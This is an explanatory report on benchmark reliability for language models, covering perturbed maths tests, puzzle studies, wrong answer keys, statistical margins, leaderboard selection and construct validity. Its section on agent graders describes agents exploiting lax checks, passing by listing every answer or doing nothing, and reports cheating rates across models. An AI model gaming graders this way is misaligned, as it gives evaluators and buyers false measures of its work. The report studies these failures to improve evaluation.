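Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models with a method that treats the 50 variants of a question as related rather than as independent evidence. Only 8 of the 20 models' scores changed by more than chance would explain. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the Apple team had reported, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. These were small models, with at most 30 billion adjustable numbers. With only 100 original questions, the method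 could also have missed modest drops in the other 12 models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found the largest drops in accuracy when they added an irrelevant clause to each question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, since size doesn't affect the count, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Across the whole set of altered questions, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65 percentage points, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

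Apple didn't release those items, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran the test with new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses, and scores on the full set dropped about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. One rejected clause said that a referee's review had turned three of a basketball player's three-point shots into two-pointers, which plausibly changes the total. On the remaining items, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

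GPT-4o was also in the original study, so its result can't be due to progress since 2024. It suggests that ambiguous clauses caused much of the drop reported there. However, the rerun relied on a model instead of people to judge the clauses, and a second model would have kept 36% of them instead of 12%. The strict filter may also have kept mainly clauses that are easy to dismiss, though the drop disappeared with the looser filter too. The kiwi question shows that some models made a plain mistake in 2024, but there is little sign that leading models still make it often in school maths.

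### Puzzles that were too long or had no solution

Another Apple team, again including Mirzadeh, tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). The team used four puzzles whose size they could adjust. They analysed 25 attempts at each size and allowed the leading models up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell and then collapsed to nearly zero. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below the token limit. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

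One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. If each move takes ten tokens to write, a solution for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks needs about 82,000, which is over the token limit. Even a perfect solver would therefore score zero on puzzles with 13 or more disks.

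In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The researchers used a boat that held three people whenever there were more than three pairs. Puzzles with six or more pairs can't be solved with a boat that size, so no answer to them could count as correct.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, raises both problems. It also argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, and recommends accepting solutions in other forms, such as a short program that generates the moves. However, programs for the Tower of Hanoi are so common that a model might recall one rather than work it out.

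The rebuttal doesn't explain the failures that came well below the token limit, but small errors could account for many of them. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will solve the puzzle with 8 disks in 77% of attempts, with 10 disks in 36% and with 12 disks in 2%. Its score falls sharply even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. Being unable to carry out a thousand steps without a mistake is a real limitation, but it is weak evidence that the models' reasoning is an illusion.

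### Following the rules of an invented language

Shortcuts should help little when the right answer looks unlike anything in the training data. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used such tasks to test the claim that models only reuse surface patterns, such as which words often occur together. They described invented languages in plain English, without examples, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five set-ups: GPT-4o, Llama 3, OLMo 2, and Qwen3 with and without step-by-step reasoning. To check for contamination, they searched eight large bodies of training text for 19 phrases from the tasks and found nothing relevant.

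In one task, the prompt included a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for an ordinary English story, those pairs typically made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in its output. When they told it that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the share was 57%. If GPT-4o had merely echoed the prompt, the shares would have been similar in both cases.

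The hardest task was a translation with about 17 rules, into a language written mainly in digits and punctuation marks that didn't appear in the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the answer key, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 had 0. Qwen3 occasionally got the translation exactly right. It is hard to see how surface patterns could produce an exact match, so the study is good evidence that at least some models form and use abstractions. The study notes that this is not evidence of human-like understanding.

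The paper also warns readers to be wary of benchmarks. The models that failed the hardest translation had impressive published scores, such as 87.6% on GSM8K for OLMo 2, and the paper's most likely explanation is that some benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. These results alone don't establish that. Translating under 17 unfamiliar rules is much harder than solving a school maths problem, and without scores from people there is no way to tell how much harder. The paper is right, though, that a plausible answer doesn't show how the model produced it.

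### Gaps that have closed and gaps that remain

Irrelevant information now causes much less trouble than the 2024 results suggested, and not only in maths. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested publicly downloadable models on four-step deductions with irrelevant rules mixed in. Most models' accuracy held steady with 32 irrelevant rules, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B still got everything right with 128. The accuracy of an older model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, fell to 65% with 64. Wording is also unlikely to have large effects on simple tasks, since Kelly and colleagues found that the leading models responded consistently to close variants of very easy prompts.

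Typing errors in questions still lower models' scores. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's scores by an average of 14.7 points when it reasoned at length, the largest drop among the leading systems tested. Scores fell most on GSM8K. The samples were small, at 100 items, and typing errors can make a question harder for people too.

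A larger gap appeared in a test of whether models can predict what a computer program will do. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 was right 99.12% of the time on the original items, but its accuracy fell by about 19.5 points when the researchers altered them. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model, beat it by at least 15 points on three of the study's other measures. Someone choosing between the two on the original score alone would have had no reason to expect that.

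## How answers are graded and scores are reported

Leaks and shortcuts affect how a model arrives at its answers. Its score also depends on how testers mark those answers and which results they publish. A marking program can reject right answers or accept wrong ones, and a company can test ten versions of a model and announce only the highest score.

### Wrong answer keys and how to find them

One question in GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths, is how much Peter paid for 20 popsicles and 4 ice cream bars. The answer is seven dollars, but the marking program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes this fault and many others. One question in a set of Thai exam questions has no correct option because the scanning software mistook a Thai seven for a three. According to one answer key for clinical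 questions, blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when in fact it rises. Other medical questions refer to a photograph or chart that the benchmark doesn't include.

Wrong keys usually lower scores, and strong models lose the most. If 5% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, at random, a model that picks the truly correct option 90% of the time loses about 4.3 points. A model that picks it 30% of the time loses only 0.3 points, because its wrong choices often match the wrong keys.

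A flawed test item can also give a better score to a model that misunderstands it. To test whether a model will write a negative stereotype, one item in a safety benchmark asks for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming South Asian "bird", slang for a woman. Models that didn't know the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better.

Experts can't afford to read all of MMLU's thousands of questions, so Truong and colleagues, who work at Stanford University, use statistics to decide which ones to read. They start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, with a 1 for every correct answer and a 0 for every wrong one. They assume that a model's total score captures everything the benchmark reveals about its ability. It follows that the probability of model i getting item j right is

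P = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the item's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Psychologists call this the Rasch model. However hard the item, a more able model has a better chance of getting it right, so success on one item should go with success on the others. An item that weak models pass and strong models fail breaks this pattern, and is more likely than most to be faulty.

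The team ranks the items by their average correlation with all the others and flags the most anomalous. A language model can then read each flagged question, along with its answer key and a few models' answers, and explain why it seems valid or invalid. Human experts make the final decision. In trials on nine benchmarks, experts read the 50 most suspicious items from each, and in the best result 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. The paper gives 84% as the maximum, but the university's news report, Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), gives it as the figure for all nine benchmarks. The team tested the language model's review separately, on the first 100 questions of GSM8K. About 30 were faulty, nearly all because of the marking program, and 98% of the questions that the model called invalid really were.

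Such faults can make a strong model rank low. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before reviewers revised the benchmark, and second from the top afterwards.

The method misses some faulty questions. Earlier reviewers had found 88 among 997 questions from GSM8K, and none of the team's statistics identified all of them, although the team's expert found 16 more. If the answer key is wrong and every model answers correctly, the question's scores are all zeros, just as they would be for a very hard question. A sound question can also look suspicious if it tests something different from the rest of the benchmark.

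### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models had failed, so questions with wrong answer keys were more likely to get in. Suppose that people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and that the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 of those sound questions and leaves 190. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones survive, because the models' correct answers don't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21% before a human reviewer sees any.

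Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could easily miss wrong answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, compared the exam's biology and chemistry answers with published research and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. The exam's makers then ran their own check and put the figure at 18%.

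In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 public questions. They passed 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many corrections affected only the worked explanation, which isn't scored, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. One correction that did change an answer was to a question about a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than always, because computer chips round numbers in slightly different ways, but in theory the second model always accepts it.

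The corrections raised the scores of all seven models in the team's table of results, which covers the text-only questions:

| Model | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

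Scores rose by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had changed. The gains on the whole exam were about a quarter as large, so roughly a quarter of the text-only questions must have had a fault that affected scores. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the corrected items right, compared with 43% on the whole exam, which fits the idea that some fairly easy questions were included only because their answer keys were wrong.

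Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and they relied partly on leading models' answers to identify wrong answer keys. Human experts made the final decisions, but the new keys may still favour the answers models tend to give, which may explain some of the gain. Still, the faults in this exam clearly made models look weaker than they were. If a quarter of the original keys are wrong, even a perfect solver could hardly score above 80%. Claude Fable 5.2's recent 74.2% may therefore be close to the ceiling, unless Anthropic used a corrected version.

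### Graders that pass work nobody did

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs, browsing websites or changing files. An agent's work is harder to grade than a short answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, the grader could pass incorrect work or fail correct work. Seven of the ten also had tasks that an agent could complete without the capability being tested, or could not complete even with it.

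One of the ten, τ-bench, tests customer service for an airline. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. An agent that does nothing also leaves the ticket unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returned only empty replies, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

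Another benchmark, KernelBench, tests how well models write fast programs for graphics chips, and checks the programs by running them on random inputs. This check can be nearly worthless if the tester chooses the inputs badly. A common function called ReLU turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so if all the random inputs are negative, a program that always outputs zero will pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that inadequate checks inflated KernelBench results by 31 points. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. When a grader only searches a reply for the correct phrase, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer.

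Graders can also be too strict. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that rejected correct fixes. But lax grading is the greater danger with agents, because a capable agent may find and exploit a gap in the grader. Benchmark makers can close many of these gaps before release. Zhu and colleagues removed a 33-point overestimate from CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by applying their checklist.

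Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports that agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% with GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% with Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and reports that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. A grader that misses cheating could therefore add many points to one model's score and almost none to another's.

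### The margin of error on a score

Luck affects a score even if the key and the grader are perfect, because a different set of questions of the same kind would have suited the model slightly better or worse. If a model has a probability p of getting each item right, and a benchmark has n independent items, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. About 95% of the time, a score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy, so the margin here is about 3.5 points either way. The range of 85% to 91% for the invented LegalReason benchmark came from the same formula. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. On a test of only 30 items, a score of 80% has a margin of about 14 points.

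Some benchmark makers publish such margins. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal version of the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, gives GPT-5's accuracy as 25.3% plus or minus 1.7 points, which matches the formula's result for 2,500 items. It lists o1 at 8.0% and Claude 4 Sonnet at 7.8%, each with a margin of 1.1 points. That difference is too small to distinguish from noise, so it doesn't justify ranking o1 above Claude 4 Sonnet.

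The margin of error on the difference between two models' scores is wider than the margin on either score. If two models each score about 80% on 500 items and their errors are unrelated, the difference has a margin of about 5 points. In practice, models tend to fail on the same hard items, so a tester who compares the results item by item can detect smaller differences.

The formula accounts only for chance in which questions the test includes, not for leaked questions or wrong answer keys. It also gives too small a margin of error when the questions come in groups of close variants, since four versions of one question carry less information than four separate questions.

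### Publishing the best of several results

Suppose a company trains ten variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, tests them all on the same 500 items, and publishes only the highest score. The highest of ten such scores is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the company can expect to report about 82.8%, a gain of nearly 3 points by luck. With 27 variants, the expected gain is about 3.6 points. The gain is smaller if the variants fail on mostly the same items, because their scores then differ less.

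A tester can also pick the best attempt at each task. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of why agents' runs go wrong, gives two ways to report the same four runs. Mean-of-4 is the average success rate, and best-of-4 is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once. If an agent has an even chance of solving each task on every attempt, its mean-of-4 is 50% and its best-of-4 is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Best-of-4 is informative when something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a proof checker in mathematics. A user who has no such check and runs the agent once should expect a 50% success rate.

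### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with a formula similar to the one used to rate chess players. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the contests between them.

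In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had privately tested many variants of their models on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

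*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that choosing the best of many variants inflates the published score, and it simulates the effect. Its figures for the gain are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that this spread determined the result. In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrank as new votes came in. An 11-point lead means winning fewer than 52% of contests, and luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size with so many votes.

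Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model to LMArena twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. Two identical models would indeed differ by this much about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can exploit that noise by submitting several variants and keeping the highest score.

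Much of the gain from private testing may come from differences between variants rather than luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the operators' objections, points out that variants can differ in quality and argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a good reply if the chosen variant is better in general. If it is only better at winning votes on Chatbot Arena, the score will overstate its capability however many people vote. Singh and colleagues found some evidence that models can learn this narrower skill. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena rightly notes that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't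 show how large any gain on the Arena itself would be.

When Meta announced Llama 4, it quoted a high Arena score for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model but released a different version for download. Surge AI, which sells training data and has a commercial interest in the quality of evaluations, says Meta tuned the experimental version to dominate the leaderboard. When asked for the time, that version gave several options with bold text and emojis but no straight answer. Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

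LMArena says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any company may use it. It first defended the policy by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company can still test dozens of variants and release the one that scored highest. LMArena later promised to label a score "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten variants at once, until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release. The label is a good safeguard against lucky scores, because the new votes played no part in the choice of variant, but it does nothing about a variant tuned to please voters.

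### What an average leaves out

A single score can hide large differences between subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. A model that scored 90% in mathematics and 56% in everything else would get about 70% overall, the same as a model that scored 70% in every subject. A hospital choosing between them would want to see their scores by subject. Faults in a benchmark can also affect some subjects more than others. Zhai and colleagues found that their corrections to the exam raised scores most in physics and in biology and medicine, so the original had understated the models' knowledge of those subjects the most.

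In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science* in 2023, Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to break down scores by item features that are likely to affect performance, and to publish the result for every item. With item-level results, other people can break down scores in ways the original testers didn't consider, compare two models on the same items, or look for faulty answer keys by the Stanford method. The Stanford AIMS Lab has assembled a table of item-level results for Humanity's Last Exam. It covers 19 models and 1,792 items, but only 39% of the cells contain a result.

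Breaking a score down by category makes each result less precise. If a tester divides 500 items evenly among 20 subjects, each subject has 25 items, and a score of 80% in one of them has a margin of error of nearly 16 points. Some subjects will look like weaknesses by chance. Reporting the detail that Burnell and colleagues request therefore also calls for larger benchmarks, or at least fewer categories chosen in advance.

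### Why rankings can survive when scores don't

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote the study of training on the test task, accepts much of this criticism but defends benchmarks. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that benchmarks can rank models correctly even if the scores themselves mean little.

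A model's score depends partly on arbitrary factors, such as how hard the questions are and how strictly the answers are marked. If these factors affect every model in the same way, the better model still scores higher. Suppose a model of true ability a receives the score f(a), where f is the same increasing function for every model. The scores then rank the models correctly, even if f is unknown.

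The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs identify the objects in photographs. In 2012 a neural network beat the other programs on it by a wide margin, which helped start the present era of AI. Researchers then competed for years on the same public test images, so there was good reason to fear that they had fitted their programs to those images. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, a serious failure if the score was supposed to measure how well programs recognise objects. But the programs finished in nearly the same order, and those that had improved most on the old images had also improved most on the new ones, so the years of competition had produced real progress despite the benchmark's flaws.

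Zhai and colleagues' corrections to Humanity's Last Exam had a similar effect. They raised every model's score by at least 7.8 points but left the order of the seven models unchanged, except for breaking a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A buyer using the exam only to pick the best of the seven would have made the same choice with either version.

The argument fails when a distortion affects some models more than others. DeepSeek-R1's jump from near the bottom of the GSM8K ranking to second place is an example, and unequal cheating could have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that weak tests had misplaced 24% of the top 50 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. ImageNet competitors mostly trained their programs on the same photographs, whereas companies that build language models choose their own data, and some of it resembles the tests more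 than the rest does. Hardt and his colleagues recommended equal practice for all models for this reason.

Even a correct ranking is not enough for some decisions. A company deciding whether to let a model handle insurance claims unsupervised needs to know how often it will be wrong, and the best model available may still not be good enough. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon also needs to know what the model can do, whatever its rank. The leading models, which buyers compare most often, are hard to rank when their scores are within a point or two of each other.

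### The proposal for an audit trail

Ganhotra wants every published ranking to have an audit trail. It would include leak checks, unstated requirements and a second score on cleaner tasks, as well as how people had reviewed the benchmark, which items they had removed and how much uncertainty remained. He imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, unaware that OpenAI has abandoned the benchmark.

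Companies already disclose some of this in footnotes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the model's SWE-bench Pro score with an asterisk and noted evidence of memorisation. Anthropic said of Claude Opus 4.7 that its own checks had flagged some benchmark problems as possibly memorised. Ganhotra objects that companies still put such scores in their headlines.

He wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks, which now appear in announcements beside the public ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming test called Expert-SWE, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not give results for other companies' models or explain how it had made or checked the test. Keeping the questions secret protects them from leaking into training data, but it also prevents anyone outside OpenAI from checking for wrong answer keys, lax grading or a favourable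 choice of tasks.

An audit trail could preserve that protection, since an outside auditor could examine the questions in confidence and publish only the error rate and the results by item number. Paying for the work would be harder. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each suspect task. Koyejo, one of the Stanford researchers who searched for faulty questions, told Stanford HAI that most benchmark makers agree measurements should be more trustworthy, but many hesitate to promise ongoing upkeep. An audit is also less useful if its details stay private. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each SWE-bench Pro task, so other testers can't simply remove the broken ones and recalculate the scores.

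## Whether a benchmark measures the capability it is named after

An audit of a hypothetical benchmark called LegalReason might confirm that its 500 questions have stayed private and that its answer key is right. The benchmark would still mislead people if 450 of the questions were about contract law. A model that knew contract law well and criminal law badly would get a high score, and anyone who went by the benchmark's name would expect the model to be good at legal reasoning in general.

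Psychologists can't measure intelligence or extraversion directly, so they judge a test's construct validity from indirect evidence. They check whether the items cover every important part of the construct. They also check that scores agree with scores on other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). If scores on a maths test correlate as strongly with scores on history tests as with scores on other maths tests, the test probably measures something broader than maths. Psychologists also compare scores with performance outside the test (predictive validity).

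### What GSM8K measures

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies ideas like these to GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. Its makers presented it as a way to probe models' informal reasoning, and said its difficulty comes from a mixture of reading comprehension and logic. A solver has to read a short story, work out how to combine the quantities in it, and do the arithmetic. A model can fail at any of these steps, and the score doesn't show which.

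Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much reading and how much logic each problem requires. They would also let a model answer with a formula and have the grading program calculate the result, so that arithmetic mistakes wouldn't lower the score. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator for this reason, but the calculator wasn't part of the benchmark, so scores can differ just because one tester supplied a calculator and another didn't.

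The items cover school word problems well because their writers worked from varied prompts, but they leave out much of mathematical reasoning, such as proving theorems and noticing that a problem has no solution.

The evidence for convergent and discriminant validity comes from correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that is high when models that score well on one test also score well on another. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 19 models on five benchmarks after subtracting the average improvement of models over time. Of the ten pairs of benchmarks, GSM8K and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, had the highest correlation, at 0.90. If GSM8K mainly measured mathematical reasoning, it should have correlated most strongly with MATH, a set of competition problems. Krakauer's explanation is that GSM8K and HumanEval both reward carrying out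 a procedure step by step. With only 19 models, however, the true correlation between the two could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.96, so the ordering of the pairs is uncertain.

A limited way to check whether GSM8K scores predict performance elsewhere is to change the names and numbers in the problems and see whether scores hold up, as *GSM-Symbolic* does. A better check would compare the scores with success at work that needs arithmetic, such as checking invoices. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths problems, though contamination has probably raised scores on it. They have more reservations about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

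### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues used GSM8K as an example in a review of 445 papers. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those and kept 522. Then 29 specialists selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

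The specialists answered 21 questions about each paper, including what the benchmark claimed to measure, where its items came from and how its makers compared models. A second specialist reviewed 46 of the papers. Agreement between the two averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below depend partly on who reviewed each paper.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, such as those of "harmlessness". So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition of their target.

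Many benchmark makers also used whatever items were easy to get, which statisticians call convenience sampling. In Bean and colleagues' results, 12.3% did so exclusively and another 27.0% in part, but their recommendations give 27.0% as the total. Only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of convenience sampling with AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them doesn't show how well it would handle awkward numbers.

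Of the papers, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, though the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as the authors' suggestion that their design better captured what users want. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

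| Recommendation | What a benchmark's makers should do |
|---|---|
| Define the target | State what the benchmark measures and leaves out, and measure its parts separately |
| Measure only the target | Test other demands, such as a strict answer format, on their own |
| Use representative items | Sample from the whole range of relevant tasks |
| Admit the limits of reused data | Explain the older test's weaknesses and compare results on both versions |
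| Prepare for contamination | Check for leaks and keep some items private |
| Use statistics | Report the number of items and the uncertainty of each score |
| Analyse errors | Find out whether models fail for lack of the capability or for another reason |
| Justify validity | Explain how the items and scoring relate to the capability and to real uses |

Bean and colleagues report that nearly every benchmark they reviewed had at least one weakness. Few tests could meet every criterion on so long a list, and they don't expect benchmarks to, so the finding is less damning than it sounds. A benchmark may also measure a capability well even if its makers never defined that capability, but the review shows that most makers had not given readers enough evidence to tell.

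It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified, and stops at 2024. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, still cite its 16% figure for statistical testing.

### The argument against "general" benchmarks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objected to claims that benchmarks measure general ability before ChatGPT was released. Its title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has rooms such as a Tall Hall and a Carrot Room, and its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

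"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" compares two of the most influential benchmarks of its time to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world. The creators of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, wanted to map the entire world of objects, but 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. The makers of GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They dropped those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement, which left nine tasks or fewer. No theory of language understanding guided the choice, and the tasks barely tested how context changes what a speaker means. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called this "an important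 milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues argue that any dataset is finite and reflects the circumstances of the people who made it, whereas a general ability is supposed to hold in any context. Adding more items wouldn't solve this. They recommend using benchmarks only for concrete tasks with a clear scope, and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors or systematically building test cases for each part of a problem.

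A benchmark's finite size does not by itself prevent it from measuring a general capability. Pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a thousand because they sample at random from a known population. GLUE had no defined population of tasks to sample from, so there is no way to say what larger set of tasks a score of 90% describes.

Fodor extended the objection to the language models of early 2025. He argues that a high score is evidence of general cognitive capability only if there is reason to think it correlates with success on other tasks, and benchmark makers seldom give one. Developers also tailor their models to the benchmarks, which weakens any such connection. Similarly, coaching raises people's IQ scores but makes the scores worse predictors of how they will do on other tasks.

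Fodor also objects to inferring what a task demands of a machine from what it demands of a person. FrontierMath is a private set of very hard mathematics problems that its creators said "demand deep theoretical understanding". Fodor replies that this may be true only of human solvers, especially since the benchmark checks the final answer and not the reasoning. He sees a hint of a difference between people and models in results on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Human experts did four times as well as non-experts on the hard questions and only twice as well on the easier ones, but models scored about the same on both.

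The GPQA result suggests that models answer differently from people, but not that they rely on shortcuts. A question may be hard for people because few have studied the topic, but a model trained on most of the published literature does not have that problem. Fodor's doubts about models' mathematical ability now look mistaken, because models have since solved open problems. But that evidence came from outside the benchmarks, and his main claim was that benchmark scores alone are not enough to show a capability.

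### One trait behind many tests

If scores on very different tests are correlated, even an arbitrary collection of tests could be a good measure of something general. This seems to be true of people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that the cause was a general intelligence, which he called g. Krakauer cites later work in which measures of g from separately designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95, so the choice of tests hardly mattered.

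Psychologists describe such patterns with a latent-variable model, "latent" meaning that nobody can observe the trait directly. For one test, it is

X = α + λξ + ε

In the equation X = α + λξ + ε, X is the score and ξ is the level of the underlying trait, with 0 as the average. α is the typical score at that average level, and λ, the loading, is the number of points each extra unit of the trait adds. ε covers everything peculiar to the test, such as lucky guesses or trouble with its answer format. With α = 50 and λ = 10, a model two units above average would typically score 70, and an ε of −3 would lower that to 67. α and λ may differ between people and language models, in which case the test lacks what Sühr and colleagues call measurement invariance.

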